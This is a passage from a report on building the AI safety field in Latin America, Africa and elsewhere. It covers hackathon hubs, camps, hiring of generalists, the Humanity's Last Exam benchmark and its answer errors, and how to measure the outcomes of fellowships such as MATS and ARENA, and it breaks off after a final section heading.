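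Bogotá's teams won two of the six main prizes and two honourable mentions. Apart had set aside three of the main prizes for Latin America, so those teams did not have to beat the best from Asia and Africa. The scores are better evidence, because Apart ranked all 216 reports from every region together. Six of Bogotá's 11 reports reached the top fifth, compared with about two expected from a typical hub, and three of those six were in the top 5 per cent. An average hub with 11 reports would do this well by luck only about 1 per cent of the time, although it is less surprising that one of 17 hubs did.

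The other 16 hub cities together placed 24 of their 118 reports, or 20 per cent, in the top fifth. That is what one would expect of average reports, so a hub alone does not seem to improve the work. (These totals may include reports by a few people who lived in the city but worked at home.) Bogotá's organiser believes his hub was the only one with expert mentors available all weekend. He also had far more applicants than participants. Either could explain Bogotá's result, but other organisers could copy the mentoring more easily.

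Sixteen participants at the hub answered Apart's survey afterwards. The organiser quotes some who enjoyed working with people from other backgrounds and found the organisers helpful. These comments are weak evidence of what the weekend achieved, because he chose which to quote and about half of the participants did not answer the survey. He also writes that the impact of a weekend event comes mostly from what happens afterwards.

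He has since held a picnic, met participants one to one and posted openings for beginners every day in a WhatsApp group. He encourages people to take BlueDot's courses and to attend an effective altruism conference in New York, though most of them would need a visa. He and one of the speakers are discussing a research group on AI control. Apart had not yet chosen which teams to invite into its programme for researchers.

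The hub's organiser thinks it was held back by his own lack of time, rather than by a lack of talent or money. Participants want to keep working, and a volunteer with a job cannot organise enough for them to do. He makes this argument while asking donors to pay him to run the hub full time, so he stands to gain from it, and since a salary would give him the time, the shortage of time is also a shortage of money. But the figures support him. The whole hub cost about $3,430, which would not pay an organiser for long, and it produced more willing people than he could look after.

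### Four ways to begin

A weekend event is the cheapest way to start. ML4Good brings an eight-day camp to a region, with separate tracks for technical work and governance. AI Safety Hub Nigeria, founded in 2025, is setting up groups inside universities. The most ambitious project is the University of Cape Town's African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, a publicly funded research centre.

| | Cost | Staff | Output | What happens afterwards |
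|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend event (Bogotá) | About $3,430, or $104 a person, with the organiser unpaid | One volunteer organiser, several helpers, nine mentors | 11 reports by 25 people | A WhatsApp group, meetings and advice, mostly from the same volunteer |
| Travelling camp (ML4Good) | About €30,000, or €1,500 a person | At least one teacher, two to four teaching assistants, sometimes a chef | About 20 people trained at each camp | Occasional meetings at conferences, and news by message |
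| Campus network (Nigeria) | No public budget; looking for first-year funding | A leadership team of six, and a student leader on each campus | A free four-week online course and campus groups, still largely planned | Coaching for applications to fellowships abroad |
| Research centre (Cape Town) | No public budget | University researchers and a partner organisation | Places planned for 15 honours, 4 master's and 1 doctoral student | Degrees, research posts and advice to governments |

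The costs in Bogotá and at ML4Good are not directly comparable, because Apart paid centrally for the prizes, judging and online platform, whereas ML4Good's figure includes teachers' pay, food and eight days' accommodation. The camp is still more than ten times as expensive per person. A former organiser said in an interview that ML4Good's founder had also tried hackathons, talks and online courses, and had concluded that a camp was the most cost-effective way to get people to commit to AI safety full time. The organiser gave no figures. The claim is plausible for people who are nearly ready to change careers, but a camp would be an expensive way to find out whether anyone in a city is interested.

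ML4Good can run many camps with few permanent staff. At the time of the interview, it had two full-time employees, hired everyone else on contract, and planned 12 camps for the year. A typical round attracts 130 to 150 applications. Because chatbots have made written answers harder to trust, staff interview about 40 applicants for 15 minutes each, mainly about their motives and plans, and then choose 20. Camps have cost as little as €22,000, and venues are cheaper in Brazil or Colombia than in Britain. Participants usually pay for their own travel but can ask for help.

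The drawback is that the teachers leave after eight days. In its *Autumn '26 Re-application*, ML4Good asks people to choose the camp for their own region, partly so that they build connections there. This works best if they can join an existing local group. Colombia has had both an ML4Good camp and the Bogotá hub, so someone introduced to AI safety at one could continue at the other.

AI Safety Hub Nigeria instead starts with people who will stay. It plans to begin at four to six universities, where trained students will hold regular meetings, teach its course and help others apply to programmes such as MATS. It also hopes to bring ARENA and ML4Good courses to Nigeria so that people can attend without travelling abroad. Student leaders cost little and know their campus, but they graduate, so each group has to find a new leader every year or two. The hub has a leadership team of six and no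 secure funding, so its organisers may soon run short of time, as their counterpart in Bogotá has.

A new group can use an existing course instead of writing its own. In 2025 ENAIS, a European network for AI safety, offered local organisers an eight-week course with application forms, advertising templates and training for discussion leaders. It also shared discussion leaders between groups, so a city with none could still take part. In earlier rounds 63 per cent of participants completed the course, a much lower share than at ARENA or on TARA's Saturday courses. But an organiser with a full-time job can run the course, and those who finish it might help with the next event.

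The African Hub is slower and harder to copy. It opened in September 2025, and the university runs it with the Global Center on AI Governance. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the British foreign ministry fund it. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* describes it as the twelfth laboratory in a network at African public universities, and the first devoted to policy and governance. The size of the grant does not seem to be public, but a different AI4D project, on AI policy in South Africa, received CA$1.25 million, which suggests that such a centre costs hundreds of times as much as a weekend event.

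For that money, a centre can offer the jobs and supervision that the cheaper methods lack. Besides the student places, UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists planned workshops on finding faults in AI systems, a course for policymakers and quarterly hackathons. By August 2026 the university had taken applications for a master's fellowship in AI governance and in mapping AI harms. It is too early to know what its graduates will do.

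Cape Town also had an active local group before it had a centre. AI Safety South Africa had run two introductory courses with more than 100 participants each, and it says it helped at least ten people decide to move into the field. It then ran the Cape Town fellowship with the university and two other organisations. The fellowship attracted over 1,000 applicants and cost about $20,500 per fellow, including a stipend of $3,000 a month, compared with $5,000 at MATS. Some fellows can go on to posts at the African Hub. The founder of AI Safety South Africa, who is not a neutral judge, has called the first fellowship a great success.

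An organiser in another city could follow a similar order, starting with a weekend event to find out who is interested and who is willing to help. A ready-made course then keeps those people meeting. A camp makes sense once there are enough people to fill it and a group for them to return to. A research centre needs a university with staff who can supervise students. At every stage, the organiser should plan the next activity before advertising the current one and use some of the budget to pay for organisers' time.

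### Sending people abroad or building research at home

Organisers disagree about what these groups are for. Some mainly want to find talented people and help them move to the existing centres, where they can work with the best researchers on the most dangerous systems. Others want to build up local research on the harm AI does in their own countries.

The Brazilian field-builder's 2023 essay is an early and cautious version of the first position. It looks back on a period, up to late 2022, when much of the value of projects in low- and middle-income countries came from finding talented people and introducing a new problem. The essay advises new organisers to start small, for instance by learning with a few colleagues, to get early criticism from experienced people, and to approach politicians only once they have a record of good work. An amateurish first meeting could make officials turn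 to other interest groups, and the damage might be hard to undo.

The essay also describes people its author had met who accepted the arguments for AI safety, emigrated for fellowships and ended up making AI more capable at large companies. The most talented might also have found opportunities abroad without help, in which case a group that helps them leave has achieved little. The first point rests on anecdotes and the second is conjecture, but both are good reasons for organisers not to count every departure as a success.

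The African Hub's founders focus first on local harms. Jonathan Shock, interim director of the UCT AI Initiative when the hub opened, accepted that threats to humanity's existence are important but said researchers had given far less attention to AI's effects on peace and security in African societies. Julius (2025), in *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*, quotes him on election disinformation, surveillance and effects on jobs. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) adds that the hub will work on the technical reliability of AI systems and defending them against attack. The hub is also a partner in AI4D's *Africa AI Safety Prize Competition*, which offered $10,000 in prizes for ways to monitor harm in communities and to evaluate AI for use in Africa.

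Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a master's student of Māori descent, went much further at the Brookings panel, calling the concern with future systems a "technological theology" that ignores the water and power data centres already consume. His criticism explains why an advertisement about superintelligence may alienate people in places with more immediate worries. But present damage does not rule out future danger, and a badly controlled AI system would harm people in Lagos too.

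The Global South AI Safety Research Network, launched in Delhi on 20 February 2026, is trying to organise local research across continents. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab in India, ITS Rio in Brazil and the Global Center on AI Governance. Urvashi Aneja, who directs Digital Futures Lab, argued that organisations close to the people who use AI can find risks that laboratory tests miss. As Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records, she announced five projects for the first year:

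- tests of AI models in several languages
- a classification of the harms AI does to people because of their gender
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- better methods of evaluation, applied to effects on jobs
- an assessment of AI tools for doctors and other health workers

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of what such tests might catch. In some African languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so a health chatbot that translates word for word could miss that she needs care quickly. A tester who speaks the language would notice the error, but a better-funded tester in California might not think to check for it.

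The network will struggle to cover many languages. Africa alone has over 2,000, and Masakhane's African Language Hub works on 50. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked how careful work with communities could extend to thousands of languages and continue as models change. Balaraman Ravindran, whose centre at IIT Madras also co-founded the network, warned that several similar networks were starting at once and urged them to coordinate. He suggested they focus on problems that no country can solve alone.

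Local knowledge is also useful for studying the risks that worry researchers at the existing centres. Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told the Brookings panel that evaluations of AI-assisted cybercrime should draw on people who know how criminals in South-East Asia operate. The region already has huge scam centres, and AI could make their frauds more convincing. Safeguards may also fail more often in languages that have little training data. Chege thinks that African researchers who became experts in testing for such failures could persuade companies to give them access to models in return for their help.

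People who leave can still help those who stay. The Bogotá hub had mentors in Europe and a Colombian speaker from OpenAI, and AI Safety South Africa counts a MATS fellow and an engineer at BlueDot among its successes. A group in a city without mentors will probably have to send some of its first members away to learn, then ask them to supervise newcomers by video. Some members who can organise events need to stay, or the group will have to start again. Organisers should ask members whether they want to emigrate instead of deciding for them.

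A group in Lagos could begin by testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests in Yoruba or Nigerian Pidgin as reliably as it does in English. The project would need Inspect, a few laptops, a small budget for access to the model and fluent speakers of the languages. It would not require GPUs or visas to work abroad. Someone with research experience should check the plan. The results would matter to Nigerians who use the model and to the company that built it.

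## Giving work to people who do not program

The organiser of the AI safety weekend in Bogotá is a political scientist, and his work, from renting a house to finding mentors, involved no programming. Many other useful jobs in AI safety involve no programming either. However, most training programmes are for researchers, and organisers often welcome other volunteers but have nothing specific for them to do.

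### Four kinds of work

| | Task | Skill | Training | Who should check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy research | Study laws and institutions, and write memos for officials | Knowledge of how a government works; clear writing | A fellowship or internship, often after a law or policy degree | Colleagues, editors and people who have worked in government |
| Operations and field-building | Run programmes, recruit people, manage money and events | Planning, reliability and judgement about people | Practice under an experienced manager | The manager and the people who use the programme |
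| Expert judgement | Write or check test questions in law, biology or a local language | Deep knowledge of the subject | Written instructions and worked examples | A second expert who answers the question independently |
| Public material | Translate, explain or proofread | Clear writing in the reader's language | A glossary, and comments on early drafts | A specialist for accuracy and a typical reader for clarity |

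A policy researcher might compare how three governments make companies report AI accidents, then write a four-page memo on which rules work best. People who work on American policy usually have to live in Washington or visit often, and some government jobs require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree. A newcomer in Lagos therefore has better prospects in Nigerian policy. The effects of policy work are also hard to judge. An editor can check a memo's facts, but a grantmaker consulted for the May 2026 review of the field's hiring needs argued that even experienced advocates rarely learn which of their actions worked.

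Field-builders often divide operations into "hard" and "soft". Hard operations include finance and law, and an organisation can usually hire an accountant who has never heard of AI safety. Soft operations include running fellowships and choosing whom to invite to them. Lucía's invented classmate in Medellín, who organises the introductory course, does soft operations and has to know which programme would suit a lawyer and which would suit a physicist. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* gives real examples. One person interviewed more than ten managers at AI safety organisations about their difficulties and turned the answers into a series of workshops on managing people. Another became chief of staff to the founder of a new organisation, and spends most of his time writing job descriptions and contacting candidates.

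Work that relies on expert judgement requires the least training because the experts already have the knowledge that is hardest to teach. A Colombian lawyer can write a test question on tenancy law without knowing how a language model works, and a nurse who speaks Yoruba can judge whether a chatbot has understood a patient.

Two of the 27 generalists helped the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about the future of AI, to publish *AI 2040: Plan A*. They proofread it, looked for faults in the website, checked some of the modelling by hand and followed the reaction online. Volunteers who write or translate explanations need both a specialist and a newcomer to read their work. The specialist can find false statements but may not notice that a paragraph is incomprehensible to anyone else. The newcomer will reveal this in a few minutes by reading the page and explaining it back in their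 own words. Because AI changes quickly, each page also needs a named person to reread it on a fixed date.

### Hundreds of applicants and few hires

In April 2026 two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, argued that generalists had become one of the scarcest groups in AI safety. Kairos runs SPAR, the part-time research programme, and supports university groups, while Constellation runs a research centre in Berkeley. After speaking to about 30 senior people in the field, they reported that an advertisement for a research job often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. An advertisement for a non-research job may attract hundreds of applicants, but only zero to five of them meet the main requirements. The May 2026 review reached a similar conclusion, but it relied partly on posts published that April, so it is not fully independent evidence.

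The main requirements were strong commitment to the mission, good knowledge of AI safety and general competence. People usually acquire that knowledge in a fellowship, but most fellowships select for research skill. An excellent hospital programme manager may therefore be turned down for a fellowship, and then for the job because she lacks the knowledge the fellowship would have given her. According to the review, personal connections are probably the most promising way in for a generalist.

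Kairos and Constellation counted about 20 research fellowships, with 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected in 2026, and roughly seven programmes for other work, with about 300 people. The imbalance is about the same in the field as a whole, where they estimated that a few thousand people do research and a few hundred do generalist work. Their estimate that programmes for field-builders led to only 5 to 10 hires a year is more worrying. Both organisations had a reason to emphasise the shortage, since they were announcing a new programme for generalists at the same time.

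The findings of a small interview study, *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, are more mixed. The interviewers approached about 20 organisations and based their findings on seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written reply. Nearly everyone indicated that they hired mostly through personal connections. Someone who matches candidates with employers said about half the jobs they filled were related to operations. But the leader of a small research organisation said hiring generalists was not among their main problems, because they had recently filled the post they needed through a referral. The interviewers were trying to become AI safety generalists themselves, and they acknowledge that this made them more likely to see a gap.

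Employers also disagreed about what to look for. Some put commitment first and assumed they could teach the rest, while others put professional skill first because they thought anyone willing to accept the field's salaries and uncertain careers was probably committed already. The study suggests that employers may mistake unfamiliarity with the field's vocabulary for a lack of commitment. A candidate from a government department could therefore be one employer's first choice and fail another's initial screening.

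Several interviewees thought an experienced professional from outside the field could learn enough about AI safety within weeks to do most generalist jobs, and one described a senior recruit who had done so and made the organisation much more efficient. A reader who had worked for an AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand was "pretty skeptical" that this could happen without a lot of individual mentoring. Another reader, who runs a careers bootcamp, was surprised to hear that experienced people were scarce, because the bootcamp attracted a fair number who wanted to enter the field.

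If the second reader is right, many of the missing generalists exist but do not know anyone who could hire them. Employers could test this fairly cheaply, since most already use work tests for operations jobs. They could give a few outsiders two weeks of paid reading and real tasks, then compare their work with that of applicants from inside the field.

Hiring more people will not help much if their knowledge leaves with them. One interviewee joined a six-year-old organisation that had no record of how it had made its decisions, and had to trace the history through a chain of former staff. An organisation in that position should have its first good operations manager write down how things work before it hires a second.

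### Programmes for generalists

Kairos and Constellation announced the Generator Residency, which brought 27 people to Berkeley from June to August 2026. Residents were to spend the first few weeks meeting people and writing project proposals, then carry out a project with its own budget. One pair organised a three-day workshop for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety. Another pair designed an eight-day course in Washington for 15 technical researchers interested in policy. Some of the work did involve programming, such as one resident's software for interviewing AI models about their own welfare.

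Most of the residents' published projects involve recruiting, training or placing other people. This follows from the argument that the field lacks generalists, but it makes the programme's value depend on later steps such as hiring. A workshop that attracts 30 professionals achieves little if employers still prefer people they already know. Kairos and Constellation hope most residents who want a job will find a full-time one within a year, so the results will not be complete until summer 2027.

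Constellation also runs Astra, a longer fellowship mainly for researchers. Constellation lists field-building among the subjects that Astra fellows can work on. The person who wrote the May 2026 review was on the field-building track, and credits Astra with providing a mentor, connections in the Bay Area and six months to learn the job full time. Yet the 2026 call for applicants, *Astra Fellowship apply by May 3rd*, mentions only two streams, one for empirical research and one for strategy and governance. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* reports that over 80 per cent of its first cohort now work full time in AI safety, but that figure covers all subjects, so it is weak evidence of how field-builders fared.

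Two newer programmes have yet to show any results. MATS's *Founding & Field-Building* describes a track in which fellows start a project or organisation with weekly advice from founders and programme directors. Gen Stream, in London, is for early-career generalists. Its founders note that the Generator Residency runs only once a year, in the United States, and they may not run a cohort of their own if too few suitable people apply.

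| | Length and place | Support | Results for generalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | Five months, Berkeley | $8,400 a month | No separate figures |
| Generator Residency | Three months, Berkeley | $6,000 a month, housing and travel | 27 residents; too early for job figures |
| MATS track | 12 weeks from January 2027, mainly Berkeley and London | $6,400 a month, housing, meals and travel | Not yet started |
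| Gen Stream | London | Not known | Still at an early stage |

All four are in Berkeley or London, so they do little for people who cannot get a visa. Kairos itself may offer more opportunities elsewhere because most of its staff work remotely. It has grown from three employees in January 2026 to 12, and has a two-year, $50 million grant from Coefficient Giving. It recently advertised ten jobs, with salaries for generalists starting at $105,000 to $145,000 outside the most expensive cities. These jobs are a serious alternative to a research career, but only for a few people.

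Kairos is also building Talent Commons, a database in which organisations share information about applicants and participants who consent. Employers with vacancies will be able to search it, and candidates can see their own entries, add to them or withdraw. This should help someone whom MATS narrowly rejected, but it will not help the hospital manager who has never applied to anything in AI safety. It could make her position worse if employers search the database instead of advertising.

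### A thousand experts write an exam

People can also contribute without changing careers. The best-documented example is Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions in more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, organised it because the best models were scoring over 90 per cent on older exams. Nearly 1,000 people in 50 countries wrote the questions, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the version published in *Nature* in 2026. Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. One question asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone, and another asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

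Each contributor had to supply a question with one clear answer and a detailed explanation of why that answer was right. Software then put the question to several leading models. A question requiring an exact answer could go forward only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could still go forward if one model guessed correctly. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

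Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored the questions and suggested improvements. Before starting, they had to look at ten or more examples that the organisers had reviewed. Each question received one to three reviews, and those that scored well went to the organisers and a second group of reviewers for approval. About 6,000 questions reached this stage. The organisers published 2,500 and kept others private to detect models that had memorised the public ones.

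*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the instructions to reviewers, who were to spend an average of three to five minutes on each question and did not have to verify an answer if this would take more than five. At four minutes a review, reviewing all 13,000 questions once would take nearly 870 hours, and reviewing each three times would take 2,600. The organisers could not have asked for a full solution to every question without many more reviewers or far fewer questions.

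### Why wrong answers got through

FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, had its own experts and AI tools check the chemistry and biology questions, and concluded that about 29 per cent had answers that conflicted with published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* links this to the short reviews. The automated test probably made the problem worse. When the official answer to a question is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, so the question passes.

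Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 30 have a wrong official answer. The models answer 810 of the 970 sound questions correctly, leaving 160, and appear to fail all 30 faulty ones. The benchmark keeps these 190 questions, so the error rate rises from 3 per cent to 16 per cent even though nobody was especially careless. Every benchmark that selects questions because models fail them has this problem, and it gets worse as models improve. If the models answered 900 of the sound questions correctly, 30 of the remaining 100 questions would be faulty.

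The organisers of the exam invited the public to report errors and recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of questions in full. They carried out two audits of 200 questions each, in which question authors could reply to experts who disagreed with them. After the first audit, they removed or revised questions with similar faults. In the second, the experts still disagreed with the official answer 15.4 per cent of the time. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so roughly 260 to 510 of the 2,500 public questions may have disputed answers.

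Not every disputed answer is wrong. Phan and colleagues mention cases in which only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. In a separate check of biology, chemistry and health questions, they found disagreement on about 18 per cent. If one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question, the figure would have been 25 per cent, much closer to FutureHouse's. Even a simple fact can be hard to settle. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) includes both a claim that nobody has ever found a snakefly, a predatory insect, in New Zealand and a reference book's statement that snakeflies were introduced there but did not become established.

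These errors mattered little while models scored low. GPT-4o scored 2.7 per cent on the exam, and GPT-5 later scored 25.3 per cent. But if 15 per cent of the official answers are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 85 per cent, and small differences between the best models' scores would depend partly on which of the wrong official answers they also gave.

A later project, *HLE-Verified* (2026), sorts the faults by whether they occur in the question, the answer or the explanation. A question may leave out a necessary assumption, for instance, or an answer may be incomplete. Other organisers could use these categories as a checklist for reviewers, and should also spend some of their prize money on checking. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 to question writers. Half of that would have paid a second expert $100 to solve each of the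 2,500 public questions without seeing the official answer.

### When participation is token

Organisers can invite many people to help, credit them all by name and still make every important decision themselves. Unpaid work also excludes people who cannot afford to volunteer. Both criticisms are often fair, so organisers need a way to tell whether participants have a real part in the work. A real part seems to require a defined output, feedback on it, credit or pay, and some influence on decisions.

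Humanity's Last Exam easily met the first condition, since contributors knew exactly what a finished question had to contain. It also did reasonably well on feedback. Reviewers had to give detailed reasons and help writers improve their questions, although a reviewer with five minutes could not do this thoroughly.

Its record on credit and pay is mixed. Everyone with an accepted question could become a co-author, and the preprint also names the students who checked questions. Being one of a thousand names is still useful to a doctoral student, especially on a paper in *Nature*. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, so at least 1,950 of the 2,500 public questions won no prize. The prizes average about $38 for each of the 13,000 questions that passed the automated test. A contributor who spent three hours on one of these questions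 could expect to earn around $13 an hour on average, and most contributors would receive nothing. That may be acceptable to a salaried professor, but it is a poor offer for a freelance translator.

The exam's weakest point is how little influence contributors had over it. The organisers decided what counted as a good question, which questions to accept and who won the prizes. They required questions in English and told reviewers to reject any about morality. In the finished exam, 41 per cent of the questions are on mathematics and 9 per cent on the humanities and social sciences. A contributor who wanted the exam to test medical advice in Swahili could not submit a question in Swahili and had no formal way to change the rule. However, contributors could defend their answers during the audits, and outside critics had some effect. After FutureHouse published its results, the organisers ran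 their own check, revised their preprint and announced a version of the exam that they would keep correcting.

By this test, the exam gave its contributors a real part in writing the questions but almost none in deciding what the exam was for. The organisers never promised them more, and an exam designed by a thousand people might never have been finished. Contributors' influence over a project's purpose matters more when its organisers claim to represent a community. If organisers make that claim when testing whether a chatbot is safe for speakers of a particular language, those speakers should help decide what counts as harm.

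Some events are for recruitment rather than participation in this sense. One Generator resident helped arrange a weekend in August 2026 for 40 leading debaters, including 20 national champions, to hear talks by people who work in AI safety. The organisers openly hoped to convince the debaters of the cause and perhaps recruit some of them. The debaters had nothing to produce and no decisions to influence. This is a reasonable way to recruit people, but citing it later as evidence that the field had consulted the public would be misleading.

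A small local project could meet all four conditions. A group in Medellín could ask lawyers and nurses to write 40 questions in Spanish about situations where bad advice from a chatbot would do harm. It could pay the writers $50 a question and pay a second expert the same to answer each question independently. The writers could choose two of the five people who decide which questions to keep, and the group could publish its reasons for rejecting the others. The experts' fees would come to $4,000, slightly more than the weekend in Bogotá cost.

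## Measuring whether a programme worked

To fund another round of a programme, field-builders have to tell donors what the last round achieved, and most do so with a survey of participants. Donors need to know how many people the programme added to AI safety research, but hardly any published figures measure this.

### Five measures, from weak to strong

Satisfaction is the easiest thing to measure but the least useful, because people can enjoy a programme without learning much. Participants gave ARENA 8.0 an average of 8.8 out of 10, and MATS has advertised a rating of 9.4. Self-rated skill is more relevant because it concerns learning, but ARENA's results showed how unreliable such ratings are, and they don't account for what participants would have learned on their own.

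Output is harder to exaggerate because other people can read it. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reports that half the participants in a BlueDot course completed a project, up from 36 per cent on the previous course. Of the projects submitted, 56 per cent were rated high-quality, up from 42 per cent. If everyone who completed a project submitted it, 28 per cent of participants produced a project rated high-quality, compared with 15 per cent before. These figures help a teacher judge whether a course is improving, but they don't show whether participants would have done equally good work without it, or whether they do any more research afterwards. BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* describes two other early signs, good attendance and a discussion leader's recommendation, as "highly lossy proxies for impact".

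Counting the alumni who work in AI safety comes closer to measuring what donors want, but the result depends on which jobs qualify. One analysis of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships estimated that about 4.5 per cent worked at the large AI companies outside their safety teams. A programme could count these people as successes, while a critic might say it had trained staff for the companies creating the danger.

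The best of the usual measures is whether a graduate took a job they would not otherwise have taken, but this leaves out the person who would have been hired instead. If a fellowship helps one of two good candidates win a post, the field still gains only one researcher. The programme has added the difference in quality between the two, plus whatever the other candidate goes on to do. That candidate may take another safety job and displace somebody else, and so on until someone leaves the field or fills a post that would have stayed empty. Displacement is therefore likely to matter most for junior posts with many good applicants, and least for senior posts that employers struggle to fill.

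### The alumni who did not reply

In 2024, MATS surveyed the 157 alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46 per cent) replied. Of those who replied, 78 per cent, or about 56 people, worked on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The true share among all alumni could be anywhere from about 36 per cent, if none of the 85 who did not reply worked on alignment, to about 90 per cent, if all of them did.

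With a response rate of *r* and a share *p* among those who reply, the true share must be between *rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*). The gap between these bounds is 1 − *r*, here 54 percentage points, however many people the survey covers. MATS would need replies from 90 per cent of its alumni to narrow the gap to 10 points. Neither extreme is likely. If half of the alumni who did not reply worked on alignment, the true share would be 63 per cent, but the survey provides no evidence that half is a better guess than a quarter.

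The 78 per cent also combines the 49 per cent of respondents who had a job or internship in alignment with the 29 per cent who did research independently, which can mean living on short grants. For jobs and internships alone, the bounds are 23 and 77 per cent.

MATS also asked alumni about its counterfactual effect. Among those who replied, 68 per cent had published alignment research, most commonly as a post on the forum LessWrong, and 78 per cent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The second figure is hard to use because it combines "probably" with "possibly", which can mean even a very small chance. A question about harm was more informative, because the answers described effects that a count of jobs would miss. One person thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, and another came away feeling they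 had no place in the field.

By autumn 2025, MATS was claiming that 80 per cent of those who graduated before 2025 worked on AI safety or security. Its call for summer 2026 gave the figure as "about 80%" of alumni. MATS did not explain its method in either announcement. It had said in 2024 that it was looking up where every alumnus worked, mostly from public information, and the 80 per cent may come from that search. If so, it is much better evidence than the survey, though "safety or security" is a broader category than alignment. The search of nine fellowships also produced a figure of around 80 per cent, but its compiler worked quickly and had no formal definition of AI safety work. A third of the people in it came from MATS, so it is only a partly independent check on MATS's figure.

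MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. It had trained about 446 fellows by the end of that year, which suggests a response rate of about 28 per cent and a gap of 72 points between the upper and lower bounds. MATS acknowledges that the replies came mainly from engaged and successful alumni. Its table of employers is also unreliable, because it places all 18 respondents from the latest cohort at a leading AI company and 94 per cent of them at an AI safety organisation.

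The survey is more useful on how MATS helped. Of the 106 respondents covered by its table, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. The accompanying text contradicts the table by saying that connections and the résumé dominate and that alumni named skill less often. The text is right only if résumés, references and connections are counted as one category, which would have 75 mentions. The distinction matters because a stronger résumé may mostly help a person get a job ahead of another candidate, whereas skill makes them better at the job.

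### Jobs agreed before the course began

At the end of ARENA 8.0, six of the 26 participants had confirmed full-time posts in AI safety. All six had agreed to take these posts before the course started, so ARENA did not get them hired, though it may have made them better at their new jobs.

Another six were in the middle of a hiring process. ARENA credits two of those processes to contacts made during the course, and its report calls them "counterfactual placements", although neither person had yet been hired. Eight others were applying for jobs, five planned to apply later and one was heading for a neighbouring field. On the last day, then, ARENA could not show that the course had got anyone a job. Five weeks is too short for most people to find work, so the last day is too early to judge the course by the jobs it led to.

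The same question applies to earlier courses. ARENA reported four confirmed offers at the end of its sixth course, but these were to pursue "or to continue pursuing" safety work, so some of the four may already have been in the field. Four of the 33 participants in ARENA 4.0, in autumn 2024, also finished with full-time posts. A reader of ARENA's report was impressed that anyone could get through a full hiring process in four weeks, and asked how they had done it and what would have happened without the course. Given what happened with ARENA 8.0, some of them may have started the hiring process before they arrived.

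### From a grant to a cost per researcher

The same reader pointed out that ARENA had received a grant of £245,895 and had brought four new people into AI safety work. That is about £61,500 per person.

The grant came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) says only that the money was to support ARENA, without mentioning a particular course. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) dates the award to July, two months before ARENA 4.0 began. An earlier grant was for £100,000, and the one after the 2024 grant was for £817,200, according to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025). The 2024 grant comes to about £7,450 for each of the 33 participants. That is a believable price for five weeks of teaching, travel and housing in London, so the grant may have paid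 for this course alone. If it also paid for new teaching material or preparation for the next course, £61,500 is too high.

The number of people is even less certain. Most of the 33 were still looking for work or planning to look. The cost per person falls with each later hire and rises with each person who would have been hired anyway. The table shows how large these effects could be, using invented numbers in every row after the first.

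| Assumption | People added | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| The four hires all happened because of ARENA | 4 | £61,500 |
| Twelve people find posts within two years, all because of ARENA | 12 | £20,500 |
| Nine of the twelve would have found posts anyway | 3 | £82,000 |
| One of the remaining three displaces an equally good candidate who leaves the field | 2 | £123,000 |

None of these figures includes the wages participants give up while they attend.

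When another reader asked about costs, ARENA's staff replied that the course was among the most cost-effective of its kind, but did not say what it cost. They also argued that a course can be useful to people who learn that AI safety is not for them. Two participants had become less sure about the field. The reader doubted that five weeks with all expenses paid was a cheap way to find that out, and suggested a hackathon instead. The weekend in Bogotá cost about $104 a person, which supports the reader's point.

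Fellowships cost more. For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. This $27,000 excludes housing, meals, travel, staff and the funded extensions of 6 to 12 months on which about three-quarters of fellows continue. If a programme spends *C* on each fellow and raises the share who work in the field from *p₀* to *p₁*, each additional researcher costs *C*/(*p₁* − *p₀*). Suppose 80 per cent of fellows end up in the field. At $27,000 per fellow, each additional researcher costs $67,500 if 40 per cent would have entered the field anyway, and $135,000 if 60 per cent would have. Fellows also produce research, so not all of this should be counted as the cost of training.

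MATS asked alumni how much money they would have needed to take part, and 30 per cent said they would have come without a stipend. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that the programme cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after such feedback, which lowers the cost per participant. But a lower stipend can exclude people without savings, and a survey of alumni is unlikely to include them.

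### Counting conversions at AI Safety Camp

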